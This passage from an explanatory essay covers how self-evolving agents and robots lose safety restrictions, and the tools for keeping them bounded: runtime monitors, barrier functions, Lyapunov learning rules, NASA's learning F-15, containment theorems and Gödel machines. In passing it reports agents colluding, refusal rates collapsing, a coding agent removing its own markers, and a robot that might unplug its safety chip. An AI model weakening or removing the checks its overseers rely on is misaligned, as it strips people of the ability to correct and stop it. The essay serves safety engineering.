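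A single agent can also lose a trained habit this way. Han and colleagues trained a small model to use a coding tool on hard maths problems, then let it solve easy problems that didn't need the tool. After five rounds, one trained version's tool use on hard problems had fallen from 57.3% to 17.2%, and its accuracy from 59.2% to 45.2%. Its weights had not changed, only the history it was given. The decline was uneven and fairly gradual, so "tipping" describes the collusion experiment better than this one.

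In a third experiment, groups of agents bargained over a number, with some assigned to push it up and others to push it down. Over six rounds, untrained agents increasingly abandoned their assigned side, but agents trained to keep to it rarely did. Training can therefore limit drift under pressure, even in a small language model.

### What carries over to robots

None of these experiments used a physical robot. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 500 papers on machines that act in the physical world, but it also relies on the misevolution results from software agents when it discusses robots that evolve.

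Zhao and colleagues' household agents are the closest to robots, and their results probably apply to robots that use a language model to plan their work and remember earlier jobs. After 200 successful deliveries, such a robot has 200 examples of how to deliver something and perhaps none of when to refuse. But the household was simulated, and a language model chose the agents' actions, which other software would normally turn into movements. A real robot might be unable to carry out some of the harmful plans, and might carry out others more dangerously than the simulation suggests.

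We can learn very little from the percentages about a small evolved controller like the two-wheeled robot's, because it has never learned to refuse anything. But such a robot can still lose its brake, by chance or through selection.

Robots can also drift in a way that software agents can't. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a survey of robots that improve themselves after deployment, adds body drift to the four routes that Shao and colleagues studied. A robot may test updates in a simulator with a model of its body. If the body wears and the model stays the same, the test can give the wrong answer, even if neither the restriction nor the network has changed. For example, a robot that travels at 2 metres per second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs 0.5 metres to stop. If worn tyres halve its braking, it needs a full metre. An update that makes the robot start braking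 0.7 metres from a person would pass in the simulator, but the real robot would hit the person.

### Screening updates and preserving restrictions

These experiments mostly let agents adapt without anyone checking the updates for safety. SE-Agent went from refusing 159 of 160 malicious requests to refusing 87. Testing the new memory on those requests before installing it would have revealed the drop.

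If each update has a 1% chance of destroying a restriction, screening with a test that catches nine out of ten such updates reduces the risk to 0.1% per update. This raises the restriction's chance of surviving 100 updates from 37% to about 90%. The calculation assumes that the test's misses are unrelated. A test that never includes a person in front of the robot, for example, will miss the loss of the brake every time.

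The owners also have to compare every version with the original. If they compare each version only with the one before and accept a drop of half a percentage point in refusals each time, the refusal rate can fall by 45 points over 90 updates, as much as SE-Agent's did. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* also recommends recording each update and the reasons for accepting it, so that a series of small losses becomes visible.

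Shao and colleagues recommend testing every change before it is deployed, keeping earlier versions that are known to be safe, and requiring human review of any change to the agent's goals or restrictions. For robots, *Self-evolving Embodied AI* (2026) adds limits on how much a system may adapt and what may trigger adaptation. These proposals are sensible, but neither work measured how well the full set of precautions preserves a restriction over hundreds of updates.

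Screening is hardest when an update is helpful where the agent learned it but harmful elsewhere, the pattern Das and colleagues looked for. The instruction to include full membership numbers is useful for insurance forms, so it would pass a test made up of more insurance forms. The owners would also have to test it on messages to friends, which requires them to guess where the agent might apply an instruction next. If they keep using the same tests to choose among updates, they may end up selecting for the ability to pass those tests, as Ofria did.

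Another approach is to give the system experience of refusing. Zhao and colleagues mixed 50 harmful tasks into their agents' experience. When the agents stored their refusals as lessons, harmful behaviour rose much less, even if their memory also contained harmful tasks they had carried out. But the agents also refused more harmless requests. A warehouse robot might similarly stop for coats on hooks as well as for people. Some owners would accept this, but others would be tempted to delete the refusals from the robot's memory.

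Freezing the weight of the two-wheeled robot's person sensor at -0.5 while the other weights evolve does not ensure that the robot will still stop for people. Selection for speed can raise the light sensors' weights to 5. With a lamp and a person both straight ahead, each wheel then gets 5 - 0.5 = 4.5, and the robot drives at the person nine times as fast as the original robot drove towards the lamp. The owners would have to retest whether the robot stops for people after every change to any weight, or install a brake outside the network that cuts the power to the wheels.

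## Keeping one adapting robot within physical limits

A brake outside the network doesn't depend on the network's weights, so neither learning nor mutation can weaken it. But it doesn't help the owners predict where the robot will go next, so whether they control the robot depends on whether they take control to include prediction.

### Predicting, bounding, correcting and stopping

People use the word "control" for four different abilities. Predicting a robot means working out in advance what it will do. Bounding it means guaranteeing that it will never do certain things, such as hit a shelf. Correcting it means changing its behaviour after something goes wrong, for instance by restoring an older version of its network. Stopping it means switching it off or taking over from it.

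People can have one of these abilities without the others. Astronomers can predict an eclipse to the second but can't stop it. Conversely, if the two-wheeled robot's motors can't drive it faster than 1 metre per second, it will be within 60 metres of its present position a minute from now. As with the chess program and its legal moves, people can be sure of this without knowing what the network will do.

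A robot is usually stopped or corrected only after something has gone wrong. If a person takes a second to notice a problem and press a button, the robot travels another metre in that time, and restoring an old network won't repair anything it has already hit.

The speed limit shows that people can keep a robot's behaviour within bounds even if nobody foresaw that behaviour. But a 60-metre limit is of little use in a warehouse 40 metres long, because a useful bound has to rule out the harm that the owners care about.

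### How a runtime monitor works

A runtime monitor is a fixed component outside the network that checks each command and overrides unsafe ones. Engineers often build it into the Simplex architecture, which combines a high-performance controller whose safety nobody can guarantee, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor that selects which of the two drives the machine. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed this design for testing complex new controllers on safety-critical machines and for updating control software while a machine was running.

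In the warehouse robot, the evolving network is the high-performance controller, and the simple controller only applies the brakes. Suppose the monitor runs ten times a second. Each check has four steps:

1. The network reads the sensors and proposes a command for the wheels.
2. The monitor calculates how far the robot would be from the nearest obstacle at the next check, and how fast it would be moving, if it carried out the command.
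3. The monitor calculates whether the robot could still stop in time from there.
4. If it could, the command goes to the wheels. Otherwise the simple controller brakes.

The third step uses the robot's speed v, the delay t before the brakes act, and the braking b:

stopping distance = vt + v²/(2b)

A robot moving at 1 metre per second, with a delay of 0.1 seconds and braking of 2 metres per second squared, covers 0.1 metres during the delay and 0.25 metres while braking. It must therefore begin to stop at least 0.35 metres from an obstacle. The combinations of distance and speed from which it can still stop are its safe set, the physical states it must never leave.

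The table shows three checks as the robot approaches a shelf at 1 metre per second.

| Distance to shelf | Proposed command | Distance at next check | Stopping distance then | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 m | Keep going at 1 m/s | 0.45 m | 0.35 m | Command goes through |
| 0.55 m | Speed up to 1.2 m/s | 0.44 m | 0.48 m | Robot brakes |
| 0.40 m | Keep going at 1 m/s | 0.30 m | 0.35 m | Robot brakes |

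In the last case the robot comes to rest 0.05 metres from the shelf.

This arithmetic doesn't use the network's weights, so the rule holds however they change. If a flipped bit turns a weight into 10^38, the network outputs an absurd wheel speed. The monitor treats this like any other command to speed up and blocks it if the robot couldn't stop afterwards.

A damaged network can also output an invalid value, and on most computers any comparison with an invalid value comes out false. A monitor that blocks a command only if the distance is less than the stopping distance would therefore let an invalid command through. The monitor must instead pass a command only if the distance is at least the stopping distance.

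In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) tested a Simplex design on a mobile robot that had to follow a path. They tried it first in simplified equations, then in a detailed simulator and finally on the physical robot. The design kept the robot safe both when they deliberately introduced faults and when a network trained by imitation drove it.

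The monitor relies on a region of attraction, the set of states from which the simple controller can bring the robot back to its path. If engineers can verify only a small region, the monitor has to take over early and often, and the robot benefits less from its network.

The simple controller also has to be a different program from the network, because copies of one program share its bugs.

A monitor limits the network's control over the robot but doesn't make the network itself trustworthy. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that this limit applies only while the assumptions behind the safety rule hold.

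### The barrier condition

A monitor that either passes a command or brakes hard makes the robot move jerkily. A gentler kind of monitor, called a safety filter, changes each command only as much as necessary to keep the robot safe. Many filters use a control barrier function h, which measures the remaining safety margin. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) defines a system as safe if it never leaves the set of states where h ≥ 0.

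For the warehouse robot, let h be the gap that would remain if it stopped as soon as it could. At 1 metre per second and 0.55 metres from the shelf, h is 0.55 - 0.35 = 0.20 metres. The filter allows only commands that satisfy the barrier condition:

dh/dt ≥ -αh

dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and α (alpha) is a positive number that the engineers choose. The condition lets the robot use up its margin quickly while the margin is large, but only slowly when the margin is small. At h = 0, the robot must not reduce the margin any further.

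With α = 2, the robot may continue at 1 metre per second, losing 1 metre of margin per second, as long as h is at least 0.5, so it can keep that speed until it is 0.85 metres from the shelf. At 0.55 metres, where h is 0.20, it may lose no more than 0.4 metres of margin per second, so it must brake at 1 metre per second squared or more, which is half its maximum braking.

Even if a robot always reduces its margin at the fastest permitted rate, the margin never reaches zero. It follows h = h₀e^(-αt), where h₀ is the starting margin and t is now the time since the start. A margin of 0.5 metres shrinks to about 0.07 metres after one second and keeps shrinking.

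If several commands satisfy the condition, the filter picks the one closest to the network's proposal (*Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads*, 2026). The network's design doesn't matter, according to *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026).

Engineers can make the filter more or less cautious by changing α. With α = 10, the robot could keep its speed until it was 0.45 metres from the shelf, and with α = 1 it would have to start slowing at 1.35 metres. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes the same trade-off for filters that work in discrete steps.

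The choice of h matters more than the choice of α. The formula for h should include the robot's stopping distance as well as its distance to the shelf. If h were only the distance to the shelf, it would still be positive for a robot that is 1 centimetre away, moving at 1 metre per second and about to crash. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains the mathematical problem. The filter can enforce the condition only if the command directly affects dh/dt, and braking changes the robot's speed first and its distance only later. With the stopping distance included in h, the command affects dh/dt directly.

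Filters can also have side effects. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses filtered systems that get stuck in the wrong place, wander off without limit or go round in circles. For example, if the lamp stands behind a shelf, a network that always steers straight at the lamp will drive the robot up to the shelf, and the filter will keep it there, safe but unable to do its task until somebody moves the robot.

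### Learning rules with a guaranteed limit

Engineers can also restrict how the network learns so that its errors stay bounded. The method goes back to 1892, when the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov showed how to prove that a system is stable without solving its equations, by finding a measure of its deviation that never grows.

Suppose the robot has to hold a set speed while it pulls a cart with an unknown load. Its speed error e is its actual speed minus the intended speed. One weight in the network, w, adds extra push, and c is the push that would exactly cancel the drag of the cart. Nobody knows c. The error changes like this, where k is the strength of the robot's ordinary speed control:

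de/dt = -ke + (w - c)

The engineers choose the learning rule dw/dt = -γe, where γ (gamma) sets the learning speed. The weight therefore grows while the robot is too slow and shrinks while it is too fast. They then combine the speed error and the error in the weight into one number:

V = e²/2 + (w - c)²/(2γ)

When they work out how V changes over time, the terms that contain the unknown c cancel, which leaves:

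dV/dt = -ke²

The right-hand side is never positive, so V never rises. Suppose the robot starts at the right speed with w = 0 and γ = 4, and the drag requires a push of at most 1. Then V starts at 0.125 or less. Because e²/2 can't exceed V, the robot's speed can never be off by more than 0.5 metres per second, and the weight stays between 0 and 2. The engineers know these limits before the robot moves, without knowing the load or how the weight will change as the robot learns.

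Gusts, bumps and sensor noise can also keep a real machine's error from shrinking to zero and make the weights slowly grow. *Lyapunov-Based Deep Neural Networks for Adaptive Control of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (2024) limits this growth with a term that pulls the weights towards zero and a step called projection, which keeps them within a fixed bound. In *A Sliced Learning Framework for Online Disturbance Identification* (2025), a controller for a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) settled more slowly when the bound on its weights was larger, but it remained stable with bounds of 1, 10 and 100.

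These guarantees can also hold when learning involves randomness. The controller in *LyLA-Therm* (2025) adds random noise to its weights as it learns, much as mutation does, and gradually reduces the noise. The proof still limits the error, but only probabilistically.

A Lyapunov proof covers only changes that follow the approved rule, so it doesn't apply if a bit flips or the system rewrites its own learning code. A runtime monitor still checks the resulting commands in either case.

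### NASA's learning F-15

NASA wanted to help pilots fly damaged aircraft, so it combined the two approaches on a modified F-15 fighter with a pilot on board. A conventional controller did most of the flying, and a neural network added corrections when the aircraft didn't respond as it should. The network learned in the air during flights in 2006, which Bomben, Smolka and colleagues describe in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*.

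The network was nearly as simple as the two-wheeled robot's, but with more inputs. It adjusted its weights 80 times a second with this rule:

dW/dt = -G(ZB + L|Z|W)

W stands for the weights, B for the inputs, and Z for a learning signal based on the aircraft's error. G sets the learning speed, and the term with L pulls the weights back towards zero. A Lyapunov proof guaranteed that the error and the weights would stay bounded. NASA also put fixed limits on the weights, gave the pilots three ways to disengage the network, and installed runtime monitors.

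The engineers were most worried about a hardover, a sudden command that pushes a control surface hard in one direction and holds it there. Larson, Burken and colleagues explain in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* that the network ran on one computer with no backup. The monitors ran on the flight control computers, which had four redundant channels.

The first monitor switched the network off when a measurement such as acceleration passed a fixed limit. When the engineers tested it with an artificial hardover that pitched the nose up, it switched the network off at 6 g (six times normal gravity), but the aircraft's momentum carried the acceleration to about 10.5 g. A robot that brakes only when it touches the shelf would overshoot in the same way. In a similar test in roll, the monitor didn't react because the sideways acceleration never reached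 its limit.

The engineers then built a "floating limiter", which checks the network's commands without waiting for the aircraft to respond. It keeps a window around the current command. The command can change at full speed inside the window, which leaves room for normal corrections, but the window itself can move only slowly. A command that keeps going in one direction soon reaches the edge, where the limiter slows it down and stops the network from learning. If the command stays at the edge for 0.1 to 0.25 seconds, depending on the axis, the conventional controller takes over. In the same hardover test, the limiter held the acceleration to about 2.3 g.

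One of the two kinds of damage NASA simulated in the flights made the aircraft less stable by changing how the small extra wings near its nose responded to the angle of the airflow. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports the effect on the phase margin, which is how much extra lag a control system can tolerate before it oscillates out of control. For the worst damage flown with learning switched on, the margin was 17.4 degrees without learning and 46.3 degrees with it.

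However, the weights never clearly settled. They kept changing as the pilot manoeuvred, and when he repeated one test, a weight reached its fixed limit. To calculate the margins, Bosworth had to treat the weights as constant at their average values. The aircraft was more stable with the network even though its weights were still changing, but he warns that further changes in the same direction could eventually have caused new vibrations.

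The other kind of damage was a jammed stabilator, one of the two movable tail surfaces that control pitch and roll. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* that learning generally improved the aircraft's response in pitch but tended to make it rock from side to side as the pilot made corrections.

The engineers traced the rocking to a weight that fed roll measurements into the pitch control. Another weight could have compensated, but it hardly changed during the task. The engineers had set the network to ignore small errors so that it wouldn't keep adjusting when the aircraft was healthy, and the rocking was small enough to be ignored. The aircraft was still unpleasant to fly, even though all the weights were within their limits.

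The team could correct this because it had recorded the weights, which were few enough to examine one by one. In *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, Burken, Hanson and colleagues describe a revised network with different inputs, simpler thresholds and slower learning during abrupt manoeuvres. Pilots rated how easily they could hold a close formation with the jammed surface, on a scale from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable). The average rating was 4 without learning, 5 with the original network and 3 with the revised one. In another manoeuvre, the largest roll error was about 14 degrees per second without learning and 7 with the revised network. The ratings came from very few flights, and the pilots also got better at flying the damaged aircraft.

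The F-15 tests show that people can keep a network that learns in flight within limits, but they are weaker evidence that this would work after an unexpected failure. NASA chose the damage in advance and set the floating limiter differently for each type and size of failure. In a real accident, nobody would know which settings to load. Bomben and colleagues admit that the heavy tuning the system needed "contradicts the promise of robustness for the unforeseen failure".

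### Drones that learn in the air

Newer flight tests have used small drones, which cost less to crash. *Lyapunov-based Adaptive Transformer (LyAT) for Control of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (2025) describes a quadrotor that flew outdoors using a controller with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The network had no prior training and learned during the flight under a Lyapunov-based rule. The drone began about 1.5 metres off course. After roughly 10 seconds its error had settled to between 0.1 and 0.3 metres, and it stayed bounded for the rest of the 240-second flight. The average (root mean square) error over the whole flight was 0.2175 metres.

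Another team restricted how much of the network could change. In *Adapting Neural Robot Dynamics on the Fly for Predictive Control* (2026), a quadrotor carried an extra 350 grams, which increased its mass by 35%. Its network had learned in simulation how the drone moves, and only 100 numbers, about 1% of its weights, could change in flight. Adjusting them reduced the position error by 21% on a figure-of-eight course and by 26% on a circle. This shows that a small, restricted change can be enough to adapt to a different body, but better accuracy does not guarantee safety.

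Both drones learned to follow a given path, so their error was easy to measure. Neither flight tested what happens if a network learns from a bad score or changes at random for months.

### When the monitor is wrong

The guarantee of 0.35 metres depends on the accuracy of the numbers used to calculate it. Extra mass lengthens the stopping distance, as worn tyres do. If the warehouse robot's mass doubled, it would need 0.60 metres to stop, and a monitor that still braked at 0.35 metres would let it hit the shelf at about 0.7 metres per second.

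This is a particular problem for robots that alter their own bodies, like the linked magnetic bars that pick up another bar to use as a walking stick. Each new part can change the robot's mass, its shape and how well it brakes. The owners could set the monitor for the heaviest body the robot could build, but that would slow the robot and restrict its movements more than necessary whenever it was lighter. Or they could keep it at walking pace after every change until it passed a braking test. They shouldn't let the network give the monitor its own estimate of the robot's mass, because a bad estimate would then disable the check on the network.

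Some models are too large or too inaccurate to use. NASA wanted a monitor on board the F-15 to calculate the stress on the airframe, but the model needed too much memory, and Bomben and colleagues concluded that it wouldn't have been accurate enough anyway. Instead, the team flew only manoeuvres in which it expected the stress to stay within 70% of the design limit, and people on the ground watched the readings.

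The monitor also needs accurate obstacle positions. If the distance sensor overestimates the distance by 0.2 metres, the robot starts braking only 0.15 metres from the shelf and hits it at almost 0.9 metres per second. Engineers can subtract the sensor's known error from every reading, but this doesn't help if the sensor fails to detect a glass door. Li and colleagues list attacks that jam sensors or feed them false signals, which can prevent a robot from sensing its surroundings correctly. For this reason, *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the Simplex design to perception, so that a safety component also backs up the learned part that interprets the sensor data.

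People are harder to allow for than shelves because they move. The robot takes 0.6 seconds to stop from 1 metre per second. In that time, a person walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second covers 0.9 metres, so the robot has to begin stopping 1.25 metres away. Even then, the person can walk into it after it has stopped.

A more basic limitation is that the owners have to define harm in quantities the robot can measure, such as distance, speed, force and temperature. They can cover the escape from the warehouse by treating the doorway as a wall on the monitor's map. But a hospital robot can deliver the wrong medicine while staying within every limit on speed and distance, and the agent that put bank details in a message about dinner didn't move anything. A physical monitor has no rule for such cases, and a second network that judged them could also make mistakes.

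Stopping has to be safe too. A wheeled robot can usually stop safely by braking, although it might block a fire exit. A drone that cuts its motors falls, so it needs a backup controller that can land it, and that controller needs working rotors.

Finally, the monitor can fail, since like any other software it can contain a bug or run on a faulty chip. But it is small enough for engineers to test much more thoroughly than a network, and they can run it on several computers, as NASA did. The network must also be unable to change the monitor, or a self-modifying program may remove it, as the coding agent removed its markers. A separate chip with read-only memory, wired between the network and the motors, prevents this without anyone having to prove how the program will modify itself.

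A robot with arms might still unplug the chip, by accident or because the robot scores better without it. The owners can wire the motors to get power only while the chip sends a steady signal, so that unplugging the chip stops the robot.

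## Proving that a self-modifying system will stay within bounds

A runtime monitor enforces only physical limits. To rule out other kinds of harm, the owners would have to know, before installing a change, how the changed program will behave. According to a well-known argument from the theory of computation, nobody can know this for every program.

### The containment argument

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, apply the argument to a superintelligence, a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than any person. A journal published the paper in 2021. Its reasoning has four premises:

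1. Containing a machine means blocking it whenever it would harm people and letting it run otherwise.
2. This requires a procedure that decides, for any program and any input, whether running the program will cause harm.
3. No such procedure exists.
4. A superintelligence could run any program on any input.

Conclusion: nobody can contain a superintelligence.

The premise that no such procedure exists is a theorem with a short proof. The proof starts from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed that no procedure can do this correctly for every program.

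Suppose a perfect halting checker existed. A programmer could then write a program called Contrary, which takes the text of any program and uses the checker to find out whether that program stops when it receives its own text as input. Contrary runs forever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. When Contrary receives its own text, it therefore runs forever if the checker's answer is that it stops, and stops if the answer is that it runs forever. The checker is wrong either way, so a perfect one can't exist.

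The same reasoning rules out a perfect checker for escapes from the warehouse. For any program T, we can write a controller that runs T without moving the robot's wheels, then drives the robot out through the door. This robot leaves the warehouse exactly when T stops. A perfect escape checker would therefore reveal, for every T, whether T stops, which is impossible. Alfonseca and colleagues use the same construction, but with an instruction that harms people instead of one that drives the robot through the door.

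Under Rice's theorem, which the mathematician H. G. Rice published in 1953, no algorithm can decide for every program whether what it computes has a given non-trivial property. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. The theorem doesn't cover how a program is written, such as whether its text is shorter than 1,000 lines, which anyone can check.

### Refusing every program without a proof

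The theorem shows that no single procedure can give the right answer for all programs. People can still prove things about particular programs, for example that a program which only counts to ten will stop.

Owners can therefore use a checker that returns "safe", "unsafe" or "unknown", and install a program only if the result is "safe". Such a checker never has to approve a harmful program, but it will refuse some harmless ones. In the warehouse example, it could refuse every controller that contains the instruction to drive out through the door, without working out whether the robot would ever reach that instruction. Robots whose controllers run T forever would then stay in the workshop, even though they would never reach the instruction.

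The premise that defines containment requires the owners to block harmful programs and let all others run. The second requirement makes containment impossible, since a rule that blocks every program would meet the first. People who mainly want to avoid harm can accept a rule that also blocks some harmless programs.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They acknowledge that formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program has a certain property, works for restricted programs and inputs, and that engineers use it for tasks such as scheduling trains. But they argue that a superintelligence would need unrestricted programs and the state of the whole world as its input to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. That may be right, but their theorem doesn't support this judgement about which machines would be useful. The judgement also has little bearing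 on a robot that fetches boxes. Unlike a coding agent that rewrites itself, the two-wheeled robot can't run arbitrary programs, because its network can only multiply two numbers by two weights, however the weights mutate.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves a similar trade-off for self-modifying systems that use a gate, a procedure that accepts or rejects each proposed change. No gate that always reaches a decision can both accept every available improvement and reject every change that isn't one. Making the gate's decisions partly random doesn't help if its error rate must stay below a fixed limit.

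A workable gate exists if the system can propose only a known, finite number of changes and the gate judges each by a test of limited length, because the gate can then try them all. But the paper shows that a series of accepted changes can raise the score on the limited test while the true score falls. For instance, if every test of the warehouse robot lasts ten minutes, a series of updates could make it steadily faster at finding the lamp but also more likely to leave after an hour.

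### What finite memory changes

The theorems assume a computer with unlimited memory. Every real robot has limited memory, which makes the halting problem solvable in principle. A computer with n bits of memory can be in at most 2^n states. If it receives no input and returns to an earlier state, it will repeat the same steps forever, so a checker has to follow it for at most 2^n steps. A robot does receive input, but its sensors can produce only a finite number of readings, and the checker could try them all.

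In practice, there are far too many states to check. The two-wheeled robot's weights take up 64 bits, which gives about 1.8 × 10^19 combinations. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would need about 585 years. For a system with one kilobyte of memory, the number of states has more than 2,400 digits.

Short programs can also run for a very long time before they stop. Alfonseca and colleagues cite a machine with only six internal states, not counting the one in which it stops, that runs for more than 10^36,534 steps. It writes more than 10^18,267 symbols, so no physical computer could finish the run. A computer's finite memory rules out such extremes, but many programs that fit in that memory would still run too long for anyone to check them by running them.

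The limit also applies only to memory that the owners have counted, and a robot that can store files on other computers has more memory than its own chips provide. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) points out that a memory limit can prevent a machine from learning some things that it could learn with unlimited memory.

### How to verify a neural network

A proof can cover an enormous number of cases without checking them one by one. For example, if both of the two-wheeled robot's sensors always read between 0 and 1, and both weights are 0.5, then one line of arithmetic shows that each wheel speed stays between 0 and 0.5 for every combination of readings.

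Larger networks are harder to check because their units apply nonlinear functions. A common one leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative sums with 0. Suppose a robot has two such units. One computes the left reading minus the right, the other computes the right minus the left, and a wheel's speed is the sum of their outputs. Each output lies between 0 and 1, so a quick check gives an upper bound of 2 for the speed. If the speed limit is 1.5, the network fails this check.

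The network is safe because the two units can't both be positive. To prove this, a checker can split the problem into cases. If the left reading is at least as high as the right, the second unit outputs 0 and the speed is at most 1. If the right reading is higher, the first unit outputs 0 and the speed is again at most 1. Splitting gives an exact answer, but each extra unit can double the number of cases, so 30 units can produce about a billion. Verification tools therefore combine splitting with rough bounds, which can prove whole groups of cases safe at once.

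This method suits precise statements about numbers, for example that a command stays within a range for all inputs in some region, or that a slight change to an image doesn't change how a network classifies it. It is much harder to prove that the robot never hits a person, because somebody first has to define which of the camera's possible images contain a person. Nobody has a suitable formula for whether a message betrays a confidence.

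A proof about one set of weights no longer applies once the weights change, but the owners can prove something about a whole range of weights instead. If the left sensor's weight is a and the right sensor's weight is b, the robot turns toward a lamp on its left when a times the left reading is greater than b times the right reading. Suppose both weights lie between 0.4 and 0.6. In the worst case, a is 0.4 and b is 0.6, and the robot still turns toward the lamp if the right reading is less than two thirds of the left reading. The same holds for a lamp on the right, with the sensors swapped.

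The owners can now accept any number of mutations, whatever their cause, without a new proof, as long as both weights stay in this range. But they must reject some good robots outside the range, such as (0.65, 0.7). The guarantee also doesn't cover changes that bypass the gate, such as a flipped bit in the robot's memory.

### Gates that judge by appearance

When no proof is available, owners can use a classifier, a program that uses a change's features or test results to estimate whether it is safe. Classifiers make mistakes, and over many updates the mistakes add up. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) examines whether a classifier could keep the total risk limited forever while still accepting an unlimited number of improvements.

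To limit the total risk, the gate has to become stricter over time. Suppose it may accept a harmful change with probability 0.01/n² at the nth update, which is 1% at the first update and one in a million at the hundredth. These probabilities add up to less than 0.017, so the chance of ever accepting a harmful change would stay below 1.7% even if every proposed change were harmful.

Making a classifier stricter usually means that it also rejects more good changes. Suppose it gives each change a safety score, the scores of good and harmful changes follow bell curves of the same width, and good changes score two standard deviations higher on average. As the classifier becomes stricter, the share of good changes it can accept falls from about 37% at the first update to about 0.3% at the hundredth.

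The paper proves that a classifier can't meet both conditions when risk limits shrink in this way. Limits that shrink more slowly can avoid this impossibility, but the number of accepted improvements still grows very slowly over any practical period. A gate that checks proofs can keep accepting improvements at a steady rate, provided somebody can find the proofs. Owners who plan 100 updates can spread a fixed amount of risk over them, so the result is less discouraging for them than for owners who want a robot to modify itself indefinitely.

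A change can also damage the owners' ability to correct the system later. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* describes this as a tension between learning and utility, the quantity an agent uses to choose its changes. A change may raise utility now but remove the conditions under which the agent can reliably learn from a limited number of examples. This can happen even if the agent makes only changes it has proved will raise utility immediately, because the proof doesn't cover later learning.

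The important condition is a limit on capacity, roughly how many different patterns a model can fit. Suppose the owners show the robot 50 situations in which it must stop. A controller with a few weights can handle all 50 only by finding something they have in common, which will probably work in the next situation too. A controller that has added millions of units to itself could memorise the 50 and fail to stop in the 51st. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that safety training and runtime guardrails are also learning or control signals, so they may stop working on a system whose capacity grows without limit. Unlimited growth removes a mathematical guarantee that the system will generalise, though large networks often generalise well without one. Still, a cap on the size of the network is easy to check.

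### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine takes the demand for proof as far as possible. As he describes it in *Gödel Machines*, it may rewrite any part of its own code, and it works like this:

1. The programmers write down axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own initial code and whatever they know about the environment.
2. They add a utility function, a formula for how well things are going, such as the total reward the machine can expect in future.
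3. A part of the program called the proof searcher systematically generates pairs, each with a possible rewrite and a possible proof.
4. When it finds a valid proof that a rewrite will increase utility, the machine carries out the rewrite.

The rewrite can even replace the proof searcher, as Schmidhuber notes in *2006* (2007), a short history of AI. He also proves that each rewrite is globally optimal, given the axioms and the utility function. This is because the proof has to compare rewriting now with continuing to search, as he summarises in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007). If waiting for a better rewrite were worth more, the machine couldn't prove that it should make the current one.

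The guarantee depends on what the programmers wrote down. If the axioms give the braking strength of new tyres, the proofs apply only to a robot with new tyres. A bad utility function does more damage. If it counts only speed, the machine could correctly prove that it should rewrite the robot so that it no longer brakes for people. To prevent this, the owners would have to require a second proof that the rewritten robot still stops for people.

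Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, find that other practical systems besides the Darwin Gödel Machine do without such proofs and rely on statistical estimates. They use Rice's theorem to show that no procedure can decide in general whether a change is an improvement, and avoid the problem by judging each change over a limited number of simulated steps.

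They also prove that if a program can rewrite all of its code, a safety rule inside that code isn't guaranteed to survive. They conclude that the rule must be stored somewhere the program can't write to, which is also the reason to put a runtime monitor on a separate chip.

### Trusting a successor's proofs

A Gödel machine that replaces its proof searcher has to rely on the new one from then on. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied this problem in 2013 in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. A "tiling" agent approves a successor much like itself, with similar goals, and that successor approves another in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

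The obstacle comes from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. Let T be a formal system, a fixed set of axioms and rules for proving statements, that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Löb's theorem is:

If T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T proves P.

Suppose P is the false statement that 0 = 1. If T is consistent, it can't prove P. By Löb's theorem, it therefore can't prove "if T proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". So T can't prove that its own proofs are reliable, even in this simple case.

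Suppose the warehouse robot could install a successor that plans better. The successor will take an action only after proving in T that the action is safe, meaning that it keeps the successor inside the warehouse. The robot can't list all the successor's future actions, so it looks for a general proof in T that any action the successor proves safe is safe. But by Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves this action safe, then it is safe" only for actions that T can already prove safe. A general proof would therefore mean that T could prove every action safe, including driving out through the door. If everything T proves is true, the robot can't find such a proof, even though the successor would be trustworthy.

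One partial solution is to give the successor a weaker system. The robot can add an axiom to T which states that proofs in T are reliable, and then approve a successor that uses plain T. But that successor can approve only a successor with a still weaker system, so a robot that expects 100 generations must start with 100 such axioms, each stating that proofs from T and the earlier axioms are reliable.

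Another approach replaces certainty with probability. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically. Armstrong didn't show that such agents would preserve their properties from one version to the next, but Demski and colleagues sketch basic results of this kind for agents that choose whatever has the highest expected utility. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang require only approximate trust in a successor over a limited number of steps.

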